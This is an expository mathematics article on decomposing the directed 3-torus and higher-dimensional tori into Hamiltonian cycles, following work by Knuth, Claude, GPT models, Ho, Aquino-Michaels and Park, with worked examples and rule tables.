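*Claude’s Cycles — Even m Playground* then states that no even m has a decomposition, reasoning that raising a coordinate twice returns to the starting vertex whenever m is even. That reason is false for m ≥ 4. With m = 4, raising i twice from 000 leads to 200, and no arc has a reverse. The page tests Claude's rule at m = 2 and m = 4 and correctly reports that it fails, but other rules could still work at m = 4. The 64-vertex table in Park's March paper is a decomposition for m = 4.

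## Building a decomposition for even m

### From separate solutions to a program

Claude found its solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 in its twenty-fourth exploration, while relying mainly on simulated annealing, a randomised search that makes many small changes to a poor assignment, keeping those that improve it and a few that don't. Knuth reports that after the next exploration, Claude concluded that such searches find solutions but "cannot give a general construction". It later found a general construction for odd m, but not for even m.

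On 2 March 2026, Stappers had Claude work on even m again for about four hours. Claude's final program fixed part of the assignment layer by layer, much like the rule for odd m, and then searched for the rest. Late in the session, Claude worked mostly on speeding up the search rather than finding a construction. The search became fast only when Stappers suggested CP-SAT, a constraint solver in Google's open-source OR-Tools package. CP-SAT lets the user directly require that the chosen arcs form a single circuit, which is the hard part of the problem, and it found solutions in seconds. These solutions showed that a partial pattern could be completed for the values of m they tried, but each new m needed its own search.

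On 4 March, Ho Boon Suan reported a program that needs no search. GPT-5.3-codex, an OpenAI model for programming, wrote the program, which computes the directions at a vertex directly from the coordinates and m, for any even m ≥ 8. Ho tested it for all even values from 8 to 200 and for some random even values between 400 and 2000. At m = 2000, the digraph has 8 billion vertices. He expected a proof by hand to be far messier than for odd m.

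### The rule in Ho's program

Two days later Ho had a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro. He had asked the model to prove that the program always gives three cycles of length m³, explain why it works, and look for simpler constructions. Knuth described the resulting 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles*, as apparently flawless.

Let h = m/2, and write the directions at a vertex as a three-letter word. For example, the word jki means that colour 0 raises j, colour 1 raises k and colour 2 raises i.

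- On layers 0 to m − 3, the word is always ijk, so each colour raises its own coordinate.
- On layer m − 1, the word is kji if i is h − 1 or h, and jki otherwise.
- On layer m − 2, the word depends on i and j as in the table below. Where a cell has two words separated by a slash, the first applies if m is divisible by 4 and the second if m leaves remainder 2.

| Layer m − 2 | j ≤ m − 3 | j = m − 2 | j = m − 1 |
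|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | ijk | kji | jik |
| i = 1 | ijk | kij | kji |
| 2 ≤ i ≤ h − 3 | ijk, but jik at j = m − 1 − i | ijk | kji |
| i = h − 2 | ikj for j ≤ h, jki at j = h + 1, then ijk | ijk / jik | kij / ikj |
| i = h − 1 | ikj, but jki at j = h | ikj / kij | kij / ikj |
| i = h | ikj, but jki at j = h − 1 | ikj / kij | kij / ikj |
| i = h + 1 | ijk for j ≤ h − 3, jik at j = h − 2, then ikj | jki / kji | ijk |
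| i ≥ h + 2 | ijk, but jik at j = m − 1 − i | kji | ijk |

When m is large, most of layer m − 2 also has the word ijk, although the table looks irregular. There are 5m − 4 exceptions if m is divisible by 4 and 5m − 3 otherwise. For m = 2000, that is 9,996 of the layer's 4 million vertices.

Every word contains each letter once, so the rule passes step 1 of the test. What remains is step 3, the return maps.

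### How two layers join the rows

A path's colour fixes its steps from layers 0 to m − 3. In colour 1, for instance, each of these m − 2 steps increases j by 1, which lowers j by 2 modulo m in total. The return map therefore depends only on the last two steps, from layers m − 2 and m − 1.

If layer m − 2 had the word ijk everywhere and layer m − 1 had jki everywhere, colour 1 would raise j on m − 1 steps and k on one step before returning to layer 0. Each return would therefore lower j by 1, raise k by 1 and leave i unchanged. The m vertices of layer 0 with a given i form a row, and colour 1 would go around each row separately, so its return map would consist of m cycles of length m. Similarly, colour 0 would go around rows of constant k and colour 2 around rows of constant j.

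This simplified assignment has 3m cycles and a cycle excess of 3m − 3. The excess is odd when m is even, so the sign obstruction applies. The real rule differs from the simplified one at the exceptional vertices of the last two layers, where all six words occur. The paths move from one row to another at those vertices.

To prove that they join all the rows, GPT-5.4 Pro uses the return-map idea a second time. It picks one row of layer 0 as a base row and records where a path that leaves a base-row vertex next meets the base row. Some paths go straight to another vertex of the base row. Others make a trip through the other rows first. The return map is a single cycle if

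1. the path meets the m vertices of the base row in a single cycle, and
2. the trips between them do not overlap and together visit every vertex of the other rows.

A question about m² vertices has now become one about m vertices, plus some bookkeeping to check that the trips cover each row.

### Colour 1 at m = 8

Colour 1 is the simplest because it makes only one trip. For m = 8, h is 4. The coordinates i and k identify each vertex of layer 0, since j must be −i − k mod 8. The base row is i = 0.

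The colour first raises j six times. On layer 6, it raises the coordinate named by the middle letter of the word in the table. On layer 7, it raises j if i is 3 or 4, and k otherwise. For example, six steps from 215 lead to 275 on layer 6. Since i = 2 and j = 7 there, the word is kij and the colour raises i, reaching 375 on layer 7. Now i = 3, so it raises j and reaches 305. The path has moved from row i = 2 to row i = 3, and k is still 5.

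In each row, exactly one vertex leads to the next row in this way. Each of the others leads to a vertex in the same row with k higher by 1 or 2. The 64 returns give the following path, which continues from the end of each line to the start of the next.

| Row | Values of k in the order visited |
|---|---|
| i = 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| i = 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| i = 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
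| i = 3 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| i = 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| i = 5 | 4, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| i = 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| i = 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The path returns from i = 7 and k = 7 to i = 0 and k = 0. It has visited all 64 vertices of layer 0, so colour 1 is a Hamiltonian cycle with 512 vertices.

The row i = 2 shows how the rule gets around the parity problem. Most steps in this row raise k by 2. If they all did, the even and odd values of k would lie on separate loops. The single step from k = 6 to k = 7 takes the path from the even values to the odd ones.

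For larger m, the path has the same shape. It visits k = 0, 1, …, m − 1 in order in every row except the four from i = h − 2 to i = h + 1. In those four rows the order of k changes, but the path completes each row before moving on. The proof covers one vertex of the row i = h − 2 as an example and leaves the remaining cases, which are routine but numerous, to the reader. The proofs for the other two colours leave similar checks.

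### The other two return maps

Colours 0 and 2 each make three trips away from the base row.

| Colour | Base row | Trips start at | Order on the base row, m divisible by 4 | Order on the base row, other even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | k = 0 | j = h − 1, h, m − 2 | j = 0, 1, …, m − 1 | j = 0, …, h − 1, h + 1, …, m − 2, h, m − 1 |
| 1 | i = 0 | k = m − 1 | k = 0, 1, …, m − 1 | k = 0, 1, …, m − 1 |
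| 2 | j = 0 | i = h − 2, h − 1, h | i = 0, …, h − 2, h, h − 1, h + 1, …, m − 1 | i = 0, 1, …, m − 1 |

At m = 8, the trips in colour 2 start at i = 2, 3 and 4, return at i = 4, 5 and 3, and visit 16, 15 and 25 vertices outside the base row. The trips in colour 0 start at j = 3, 4 and 6, return at j = 4, 5 and 7, and visit 17, 18 and 21 vertices. In each of these two colours, the total is 56, which is every vertex outside the base row. Following the rule by hand at m = 8 confirms these trips and the one in colour 1.

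It matters where each of the three trips comes back, because the wrong order would break the base row into several cycles, even though the trips would still cover everything. In an ordinary row of colour 2, the trips enter at three neighbouring vertices. Two of them leave for the next row at once, while the third runs along the rest of the row and leaves from the other side of them. Their order therefore rotates by one place in each ordinary row, and three rotations restore it. If nothing else changed the order, the final order would depend on the number of ordinary rows mod 3, and the rule might fail for a third of all even m.

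The three middle rows, j = h − 1 to j = h + 1, prevent this because together they swap two of the trips. Let r be the rotation and t the swap. Rotating, swapping and rotating again has the same effect as swapping alone, so rtr = t. The trips go through h − 2 rotations before the middle rows and h − 4 after them, followed by a relabelling of the entry points that counts as two more. The total effect is r^(h−2) t r^(h−2), which always equals t. The last two rows then return the trips to the base row in the order shown in the table.

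A similar cancellation works for colour 0. Its path sometimes raises k on both of the last two layers and skips a row. At m = 8, the trip from j = 3 skips the row k = 4 and the trip from j = 4 skips k = 5. The skipped rows depend on whether h is even or odd, so the proof treats the two cases separately.

### Aquino-Michaels's construction

Keston Aquino-Michaels independently found a decomposition for even m while working with GPT and Claude together. Knuth calls it elegant and "considerably simpler" than Ho's program. Knuth's note does not print the rule but refers readers to the 20-page paper *Completing Claude's Cycles*, which also contains a separate construction for odd m. Ho's prompt had also asked about simpler constructions, but GPT-5.4 Pro's proof uses the program's rule, so the simplification is Aquino-Michaels's contribution.

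### Park's Route E

Also in March, Park proved the even case with a rule that begins at m = 6. Because of the sign obstruction, this rule, called Route E, specifies the directions from scratch. It is exceptional on layers 0, 1 and 2:

- On layers 3 to m − 1, the word is ijk.
- On layer 2, it is kji if j = 0 and ijk otherwise.
- On layer 1, it is jik if i = 0 and kij otherwise.
- On layer 0, it is jki except on a few thin tracks. If m leaves remainder 0 or 2 when divided by 6, the exceptions are those in the next table.

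| Word on layer 0 | Vertices (i, j, k) |
|---|---|
| jik | (0, 0, 0); (i, 1, m − 1 − i) for 1 ≤ i ≤ m − 3; (m − 1, 2, m − 1) |
| ikj | (0, 1, m − 1); (i, m − i, 0) for 1 ≤ i ≤ m − 3; (m − 1, 0, 1) |
| kji | (0, j, m − j) for 2 ≤ j ≤ m − 1; (1, 0, m − 1) |
| ijk | (m − 2, 1, 1) |
| kij | (m − 2, 2, 0) |

The first three rows of the table follow the lines j = 1, k = 0 and i = 0 across layer 0, with small corrections at the ends. There are 3m − 1 exceptional vertices in all.

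Away from these exceptions, a return changes (i, k) by (−2, +1) in colour 0, by (+1, +1) in colour 1 and by (+1, −2) in colour 2. Repeating any of these changes m times leads back to the start, so without the exceptions each colour would split into m cycles of length m on layer 0, which Park calls lanes. Lanes play the same role as the rows in GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, and the exceptional vertices again move the path from one lane to another.

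Park also reduces the problem to m base vertices, one in each lane. For colours 0 and 1, these are the vertices of layer 0 with k = 0, and for colour 2, those with j = 0. Instead of following the coverage row by row, Park works out which base vertex comes after each one and how many returns to layer 0 it takes to get there. If the base vertices form a single cycle and the numbers of returns add up to m², the returns visit all m² vertices of layer 0 in a single cycle.

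In the smallest case, m = 6, colour 2 starts at 000 and raises k twice, then i once, because j = 0 on layer 2, and then k three more times. After a single return, it arrives at 105, the base vertex with i = 1. This return from 0 to 1 is therefore the first entry in the last line below.

| Colour, m = 6 | Values of i at the base vertices, in order | Returns needed to reach the next one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
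| 0 | 0, 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 | 1, 11, 5, 9, 5, 5 | 36 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 1, 8, 9, 9, 8, 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1, 5, 6, 6, 6, 12 | 36 |

Each line contains all six base vertices, and each total is 6². For colour 2, the pattern is the same at every even m ≥ 6. The path goes from i = 0 to 1, then to m − 1, then down one at a time to 2, and back to 0. The numbers of returns add up to 1 + (m − 1) + m(m − 3) + 2m = m².

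Colour 1 is harder because i usually goes up by 3 from one base vertex to the next. The base vertices then form three long runs, and only the exceptional steps near the ends can link them. From i = m − 3, m − 2 and m − 1, the path goes to 1, 0 and 3 respectively. At m = 8 this gives the required single cycle, 0, 2, 5, 1, 4, 7, 3, 6 and back to 0. At m = 10 every run leads back to its own start, which gives three separate cycles, (0, 2, 5, 8), (1, 4, 7) and (3, 6, 9). This explains why Park's preliminary rule failed for every m ≥ 10 that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6.

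For those m, Park adds another track of exceptions along i = 1 on layer 0 and adjusts a few vertices near it. Colour 1 now usually moves up by 2 from an even base vertex and by 6 from an odd one. At m = 10, the base vertices form the single cycle 0, 2, 5, 1, 3, 9, 7, 4, 6, 8. Small corrections at the ends of the old tracks would not have been enough. Park shows that without the new track, but with the other adjustments kept, the paths of colour 1 from i = 1 and i = m − 1 both lead to i = 3, so colour 1 is no longer a permutation.

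The new track also affects colour 0, which usually moved up by 2 and now moves up by 4. The order in which its runs link up depends on whether m leaves remainder 4 or 10 when divided by 12. This complicates the proof, but the rule needs no further cases.

Neither proof is short. Ho's rule has a complicated layer m − 2 but works the same way for every remainder of m mod 3, because the rotations cancel. Route E has much simpler tracks, but they need repairs when m leaves remainder 4 mod 6. I would trust the result for even m on either proof alone, and having two proofs based on quite different rules makes an undetected mistake in the result even less likely. Park also reports a Lean formalisation that covers the rule for odd m and Route E.

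### The cases m = 4 and m = 6

Ho's rule does not work below m = 8. At m = 6, h − 2 equals 1, so the table for layer 4 would contain two conflicting instructions for i = 1. Route E covers m = 6, and Stappers and Claude had each found a solution for that value by computer.

Route E does not cover m = 4. Park's 64-vertex table for that case is below. Each cell lists the words for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

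| m = 4 | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | kji, ijk, jki, ikj | kij, ikj, jki, kji | jki, ijk, kij, kji | kij, kij, kji, jik |
| i = 1 | jki, kji, jki, kji | jik, ikj, kij, ijk | ikj, kij, kji, jki | kji, kij, ijk, kij |
| i = 2 | ikj, kji, kij, ikj | ijk, kij, jki, kji | kji, jki, kji, jik | jik, jik, ijk, kji |
| i = 3 | ikj, kij, ijk, jki | kji, kji, jki, ikj | kij, ikj, kij, kji | kij, jki, kij, kji |

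Following each colour from 000 and noting only the vertices of layer 0, which come up every four steps, gives:

- Colour 0: 000, 112, 310, 323, 121, 130, 332, 301, 022, 031, 103, 220, 202, 013, 211, 233, and back to 000.
- Colour 1: 000, 220, 130, 112, 323, 301, 013, 233, 211, 022, 103, 121, 202, 310, 031, 332, and back to 000.
- Colour 2: 000, 211, 031, 202, 112, 332, 013, 121, 301, 022, 103, 323, 220, 310, 130, 233, and back to 000.

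Each line contains all 16 vertices of layer 0, so each colour is a Hamiltonian cycle of length 64.

The next table compares the constructions. A layer is special if the word differs from ijk anywhere on it. Dashes mark details of Aquino-Michaels's construction that are in the original paper but not in Knuth's note.

| Construction | Range of m | Special layers | Separate cases | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
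| Claude's searches | 4, 6, 8 | No general pattern | One search per m | Finite check |
| Stappers's searches | 4 to 16 | No general pattern | One search per m | Finite check |
| Ho's program | Even m ≥ 8 | 2 | 2, by m mod 4 | Written proof by GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Aquino-Michaels | Even m | – | – | – |
| Park's Route E | Even m ≥ 6 | 3 | 2, by m mod 6 | Written proof, formalised in Lean |
| Park's table | 4 | 4 | 1 | Finite check |

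Route E and the table for m = 4, together with any of the rules for odd m, settle every m ≥ 3 in three dimensions. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof gives the same result when combined with separate solutions for m = 4 and m = 6. At the end of August, Google (2026) announced that a team of Gemini agents had solved "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" with a proof checked in Lean. Park's September construction gives another proof for every even m ≥ 4.

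## Other solutions for odd m, and the search for symmetric ones

Claude's rule is one of many that work for every odd m. After proving it correct, Knuth counted the solutions of the same form, partly to see whether Claude had found the nicest one.

### Counting the rules of Claude's type

Knuth calls a rule "Claude-like" if the directions at a vertex depend only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m − 1 or something else. That gives 27 situations, and a Claude-like rule assigns one of the six words to each. For m = 3, "something else" can only mean 1, so each situation matches exactly one of the 27 vertices. Every assignment of directions on D_3(3) therefore corresponds to one Claude-like rule.

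A Hamiltonian cycle of D_3(3) is generalizable if the extension described earlier, which treats all middle values alike, gives a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd m. Knuth proved that a Claude-like rule gives a decomposition for all odd m > 1 exactly when each of its three colours at m = 3 is a generalizable cycle.

The proof uses the fact that each colour at a larger m is the extension of the same colour at m = 3. The rule therefore gives three Hamiltonian cycles for every odd m exactly when all three colours are generalizable. The colours share no arcs, because the word at each vertex is copied from D_3(3) and contains each letter once.

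This makes the count finite. Knuth looked for sets of three Hamiltonian cycles of D_3(3) that together contain each of the 81 arcs exactly once, first among all the cycles and then among the generalizable ones.

| | All, at m = 3 | Those that extend to every odd m |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 11,502 | 996 |
| Decompositions | 4,554 | 760 |

So exactly 760 Claude-like decompositions work for all odd m. That is about one in six of the 4,554, although only about one cycle in twelve generalizes. If the three cycles of a decomposition generalized independently, only about three of the 4,554 decompositions would generalize, so generalizable cycles occur together far more often than chance would predict.

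Knuth examined several of the 760 and found that they behave somewhat differently, but none struck him as nicer than Claude's. He had not yet looked at number 369 on his list, which is Reitbauer's rule.

The figure of 760 counts each rule separately from its mirror image under swapping i and j, so there are fewer essentially different rules. It leaves out rules with other special cases, such as one that singles out i = 1 or a layer in the middle, and rules that work for only some odd m. It also can't be used to estimate how many decompositions D_3(5) has, because only 6²⁷ of the 6¹²⁵ ways to assign directions at m = 5 come from Claude-like rules.

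### Park's five exchanges

In the March paper, Park reaches a solution for odd m by two-colour exchanges. Each colour starts out raising its own coordinate, and the exchanges are:

1. colours 0 and 1 on the line k = 0 of layer 0;
2. colours 0 and 2 on all of layer 0;
3. colours 0 and 1 on all of layer 0;
4. colours 0 and 1 on the line k = 0 of layer 1;
5. colours 0 and 2 on all of layer 1.

The exchanges on the lines are valid for the same reason as the row exchanges that produce Reitbauer's rule. The result is a rule with two special layers:

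| Layer | k = 0 | k ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | ikj | jki |
| s = 1 | kij | kji |
| all others | ijk | ijk |

On layer 0, k now serves as the clock and i collects the carries.

| Colour | Change in k at each return | Change in i at each return | Change in i over m returns (m odd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −2, or −1 if k = 0 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | 0, or +1 if k = m − 1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2, or 0 if k = 0 | −2 |

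All the clock steps and totals are units when m is odd, so each colour is a Hamiltonian cycle. Park also shows that a change of coordinates turns each of the three return maps into the same counter. For colour 0, the new coordinates are k and i + 2k.

This rule is not literally Claude-like, since its special layers are 0 and 1 instead of m − 1 and 0. But subtracting 1 from every i renumbers the layers, and exchanging the names of j and k makes the rule depend on j and s alone, so it is equivalent to one of the 760. It is not equivalent to Reitbauer's rule, because shifting and renaming coordinates can't change the number of cycles, and at m = 4 Park's rule has eight cycles in total while Reitbauer's has four.

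### Three cycles that are rotations of one another

A decomposition would be more elegant if its three cycles were copies of a single cycle. The natural way to copy a cycle is to rotate the coordinates, moving the value of i to j, that of j to k, and that of k to i. In a symmetric decomposition, this rotation turns colour 0 into colour 1, colour 1 into colour 2, and colour 2 into colour 0, so it is enough to prove that colour 0 is Hamiltonian.

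The remaining condition is that the three colours share no arcs. Number the directions i, j and k as 0, 1 and 2, and suppose colour 0 raises a at the vertex ijk, b at jki and c at kij. By symmetry, colour 1 raises b + 1 at ijk and colour 2 raises c + 2, both mod 3. The three directions at ijk are different in only two situations:

- colour 0 raises the same coordinate at all three vertices, so a = b = c;
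- colour 0 raises a different coordinate at each, with b = a + 1 and c = a + 2.

Vertices with i = j = k meet the condition automatically.

In its first exploration, Claude looked for simple patterns of a related kind. It used only the words ijk, jki and kij, and chose among them by a linear or simple quadratic formula in the coordinates. None of the formulas it tried worked.

The rotated Gray-code cycles of exploration 27 came much closer. The original cycle raises i on every layer except m − 1, where it raises k if i = 0 and j otherwise. The rotated copies collide only on layer m − 1, at every vertex with at least one coordinate equal to 0. There, colour 0 raises j at some of the three rotated vertices and k at the others, which is neither of the permitted patterns. For m = 3, colours 1 and 2 both lead from 002 to 102, and no colour leads from 002 to 012. The lines i = 0, j = 0 and k =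 0 each contain m vertices of the layer, and each pair of lines meets once, which gives the 3(m − 1) conflicts that Claude reported.

Two explorations later, Claude concluded that many plausible repairs were impossible. It wrote that this "kills the 'single-hyperplane + rotation' approach entirely", the hyperplane being a single layer with special directions. It added that the direction must be allowed to vary among the three rotated vertices. Knuth's note reports the conclusion without the argument. The rule Claude found soon afterwards has no rotational symmetry.

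Knuth then checked the 760 solutions for symmetry. To his surprise, 136 of them remain generalizable when the coordinates are rotated from ijk to jki, but none remain generalizable under both that rotation and the one to kij. A symmetric decomposition is unchanged by either rotation, so it would remain generalizable under both. Therefore, no Claude-like rule that works for all odd m is symmetric.

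That doesn't rule out symmetric decompositions of another form, or for particular values of m. One exists for m = 3. Let colour 0 raise coordinate number j − k (mod 3) on layer 0, coordinate i on layer 1, and coordinate number j − k + 1 (mod 3) on layer 2. Its path is

One Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3 visits the vertices in the order 000, 100, 200, 210, 220, 020, 120, 121, 221, 222, 022, 122, 102, 112, 212, 012, 010, 110, 111, 211, 011, 021, 001, 101, 201, 202, 002, and then returns to 000.

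Moving the last digit of every vertex in colour 0 to the front gives colour 1, and repeating this gives colour 2. Knuth's result implies that this solution does not extend to all odd m in the Claude-like way. The extension already fails at m = 5, where colour 0 would lead from both 113 and 203 to 213.

### Symmetric solutions for even m

For even m, the September construction settles the matter. Park relates the three colours by a rotation in order to prove only one of them Hamiltonian. The special layer can be any layer, and if it is layer 0, the relation is exactly the rotation of i, j and k. Colour 0 then follows this table on layer 0:

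| Vertex of layer 0 | Colour 0 raises |
|---|---|
| k = 0 and j ≠ 0 | j, but k if j = m − 1 |
| j = 0 and k ≠ 0 | k, but j if k = m − 1 |
| (0, 1, m − 1) | k |
| (0, m − 1, 1) | j |
| all others | i |

On each of the other layers it uses a single direction. If m is not divisible by 3, it raises j on one layer and k on the other m − 2, in any order. If m is divisible by 3, it raises j on one layer, k on three and i on the rest. Rotation gives the other two colours, so every even m ≥ 4 has a symmetric decomposition.

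For m = 4, with j raised on layer 1 and k on layers 2 and 3, colour 0 visits layer 0 in the order

000, 112, 220, 202, 211, 323, 031, 013, 022, 130, 103, 121, 233, 301, 310, 332, and back to 000.

For general m, Park follows the path through the m − 1 vertices of layer 0 with k = 0 and j ≠ 0. When m is not divisible by 3, the next value of j is found by adding m/2 + 1 to the current value modulo m − 1, then replacing a result of 1 by m/2, a result of m/2 by m/2 + 1, and a result of m/2 + 1 by 1. At m = 8 this gives the single cycle 1, 6, 5, 3, 4, 2, 7. The lengths of the stretches between these vertices show that the path also covers the rest of the layer.

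This rule has one special layer and full rotational symmetry, so Claude's conclusion about that approach was too broad, at least for even m. But Claude was right about varying the direction. For 1 < t < m − 1, colour 0 raises i at (0, t, −t), j at (t, −t, 0) and k at (−t, 0, t).

### What is known for odd m

When m is odd, the sign argument rules out a decomposition with this special layer alone. Two such layers restore the sign, and for m = 5 they are enough. Let colour 0 follow the table on layer 0, and on layer 1 apply the same table to i − 2, j − 2 and k − 2, so that 222 takes the place of 000. Let it raise j on layer 2 and k on layers 3 and 4. From 212, for example, it raises i to reach 312. Subtracting 2 from each coordinate gives (1, 4, 0), so it raises k next, then j, then k twice, and returns to layer 0 at 320. Its visits to layer 0 are

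The sequence goes 000, 212, 320, 442, 014, 122, 334, 041, 113, 230, 302, 410, 433, 140, 203, 311, 023, 131, 244, 401, 424, 032, 104, 221, 343, and back to 000.

All 25 vertices appear, so colour 0 is Hamiltonian, and its two rotations complete the decomposition. The centre 222 lies on layer 1 because 2 + 2 + 2 ≡ 1 (mod 5), which makes the second special layer symmetric.

| m | Symmetric decomposition of D_3(m) |
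|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible, since no decomposition exists |
| 3 and 5 | Exists, by the paths above |
| Every even m ≥ 4 | Exists, by Park's September construction |
| Odd m ≥ 7 | No general construction or impossibility proof in Knuth's note or Park's papers |

The examples for m = 3 and m = 5 rule out an obstruction that applies to every odd m, but they use different patterns and don't give a general method. Whether a symmetric decomposition exists for larger odd m appears to be open.

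A symmetric construction for all odd m does exist in five dimensions. Park (2026) gives one in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*. It uses a single special layer, where the directions depend on which coordinates are zero after a shift of origin. Up to that shift, the five cycles are coordinate rotations of one another, so Park only has to check one of them.

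## Every dimension for odd m

The five-dimensional construction, from April 2026, was one of several steps towards a theorem for all dimensions. Park settled dimension 3 in March and dimension 7 in early May, and had a proof for every dimension and every odd m by 10 May. Much shorter proofs followed in June and September. They build up any number of dimensions by repeating one operation, coordinate splitting.

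### Why dimensions 5 and 7 came first

Decompositions in some dimensions follow from those in smaller ones. For example, a vertex of D_4(m) is a pair of vertices of D_2(m), and each arc of D_4(m) moves one member of the pair along an arc of D_2(m). Since D_2(m) decomposes into two Hamiltonian cycles, the arcs of D_4(m) split into two sets according to which cycle the moving member follows. Within each set, either member can move along the same cycle of length m², so the set forms a copy of D_2(m²). Each copy decomposes into two Hamiltonian cycles, which gives four for D_4(m).

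In the same way, decompositions of D_a(m) and D_b(m^a) give a decomposition of D_ab(m). For odd m, this settles every composite dimension whose prime factors are settled. Each prime dimension needs its own construction, and the first primes after 3 are 5 and 7. The layer and return-map test works as before, except that layer 0 has m^(d−1) vertices.

In the symmetric five-dimensional rule that Park found, the directions on the special layer depend on which shifted coordinates are zero. These coordinates add up to 0, so it is impossible for exactly four of them to be zero, which leaves 27 possible patterns. A table lists the directions for seven patterns, and rotating these gives the rest. To prove that the special layer maps one-to-one onto the next, Park lists the vertices that colour 0 reaches from each pattern and checks that the 27 lists cover the next layer without overlapping. For m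 ≥ 5, the proof then follows colour 0 through the m(m − 1) vertices of the special layer at which it raises one particular coordinate. These vertices form a single cycle, and the numbers of returns between them add up to m⁴. At m = 5 there are 20 such vertices, and reaching the next one takes 15, 30 or 40 returns from 16 of them, 4 from three of them and 113 from the last, for a total of 625. The rule covers layers 0 to 3, but D_5(3) has only three layers, so for m = 3 Park uses a shorter rule and prints all 81 vertices of the return cycle.

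For seven dimensions, *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (Park, 2026) replaces the table of patterns with a counting argument. On each layer, each of the seven colours gets a different type of move, called 0, Δ, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The seven types use seven different directions at every vertex, and each type maps the layer one-to-one onto the next, so steps 1 and 2 of the test hold however the types are assigned. Step 3 depends only on N_t, the number of layers on which a colour gets type t. The colour's return map is a single cycle if N_0 and the five differences N_2 − N_Δ, …, N_6 − N_Δ are all units mod m. At m = 7, for example, one colour gets type 0 once, Δ twice and type 6 four times, so the differences are −2 four times and 2 once. Park gives suitable counts for all seven colours at every odd m ≥ 7, and a theorem of Kőnig on matchings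 guarantees that types can be assigned on the m layers to match these counts.

The counting argument cannot work for m = 3 or m = 5. Since N_0 must be a unit, every colour needs type 0 on at least one layer. Only one colour gets type 0 on each layer, so seven colours need at least seven layers. Park points out that this is a limit of the method, and that D_7(3) and D_7(5) need not be otherwise harder than their neighbours. Park found decompositions for the two remaining values by computer search. Each colour's return map has 729 vertices for m = 3 and 15,625 for m = 5, so Park leaves the full tables to a Lean check.

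### The first proof for all dimensions

*Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori at odd moduli* (Park, 2026) extends the counting argument to every odd dimension d ≥ 5 when m ≥ d. As in seven dimensions, the condition arises because each of the d colours needs type 0 at least once.

If m is smaller than d, the proof starts from a decomposition in a lower dimension b and adds the missing directions. It corrects the counts through small exchanges between colours. Each exchange needs its own vertex, so there must be enough vertices for all of them. For d = 2b + 1, the condition is m^b > m(2b + 1)(b + 1). When m = 3, a decomposition in dimension 5 gives one in dimension 11, because 243 > 198. The method can't get from dimension 3 to dimension 7 when m is 3 or 5, because 27 < 84 and 125 < 140.

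Direct constructions cover dimensions 2, 3, 5 and 7, and products cover 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. All larger dimensions follow from smaller ones, because every odd one is 2b + 1 for some b ≥ 5 and every even one is twice a smaller dimension.

| Result, for odd m | General argument covers | Finite certificates cover |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 3, March | m ≥ 3 | – |
| Dimension 5, April | m ≥ 5 | m = 3 |
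| Dimension 7, early May | m ≥ 7 | m = 3 and 5 |
| All dimensions, by 10 May | All other cases | The three cases above |
| All dimensions, June and September | m ≥ 3 | – |

The May proof is complete, but it combines several unrelated constructions, and the seven-dimensional tables alone contain 5,103 values for m = 3 and 109,375 for m = 5. *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (Park, 2026), dated 20 June, proves the same theorem without these constructions.

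### How to split a coordinate

Coordinate splitting starts with too few directions and adds them one at a time. Every colour is a Hamiltonian cycle at the start and remains one after each split.

1. Place m vertices, numbered 0 to m − 1, in a ring, and draw d parallel arcs from each vertex x to x + 1. Give each of the d colours one of the parallel arcs at every vertex. Each colour is now a Hamiltonian cycle of length m, and all d colours share one direction.
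2. At each vertex, choose some of the colours that share the direction. The chosen colours will take a new direction, and the others will keep the old one.
3. Replace the coordinate x by two coordinates, u and z, with u + z ≡ x (mod m). The old direction now raises u and the new one raises z.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with any direction that at least two colours still share.

Raising either u or z by 1 raises x by 1. Each colour therefore moves through the old vertices in the same order as before the split, and z records how often that colour has taken the new direction.

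The number of chosen colours must be the same at every vertex, because every vertex needs the same number of parallel arcs in the new direction. Park always chooses half of the colours that share the direction, rounded down. For d = 5, one possible sequence of splits is

5 → 3 + 2 → 2 + 1 + 2 → 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 → 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1,

where each number counts the colours that share a direction. Every split adds one direction. After d − 1 splits there are d directions with one colour each at every vertex, and the digraph is D_d(m). For m = 3 and d = 5, the number of vertices grows from 3 to 9, 27, 81 and finally 243.

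The two new coordinates always add up to the old one. The position on the original ring is therefore the sum of all the final coordinates mod m, and each vertex of the ring becomes one layer of D_d(m).

No two colours share an arc. At every vertex, there are exactly as many arcs available in the new direction as chosen colours, and exactly as many in the old direction as remaining colours. However, a colour could still break up into several cycles instead of forming one.

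### The unit-total lemma

Call the number of vertices at which a colour takes the new direction its total for that split. The lemma that drives the proof is short:

If a colour is a Hamiltonian cycle before a split and its total is a unit mod m, it is a Hamiltonian cycle after the split.

To prove it, suppose there are N vertices before the split and the colour's total is T. Write each new vertex as a pair (x, z), where x is now any vertex from before the split, and follow the colour from (x, z). The path first returns to the same x after N steps. In those steps it visits every old vertex once, so it takes the new direction T times and reaches (x, z + T).

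This is again a clock with a carry, where the old Hamiltonian cycle is the clock. The clock now has N values instead of m, and the carries add up in z. As before, there are gcd(T, m) cycles of equal length, so the colour forms a single cycle exactly when T is a unit modulo m. For example, with m = 9 and T = 3, there would be three cycles.

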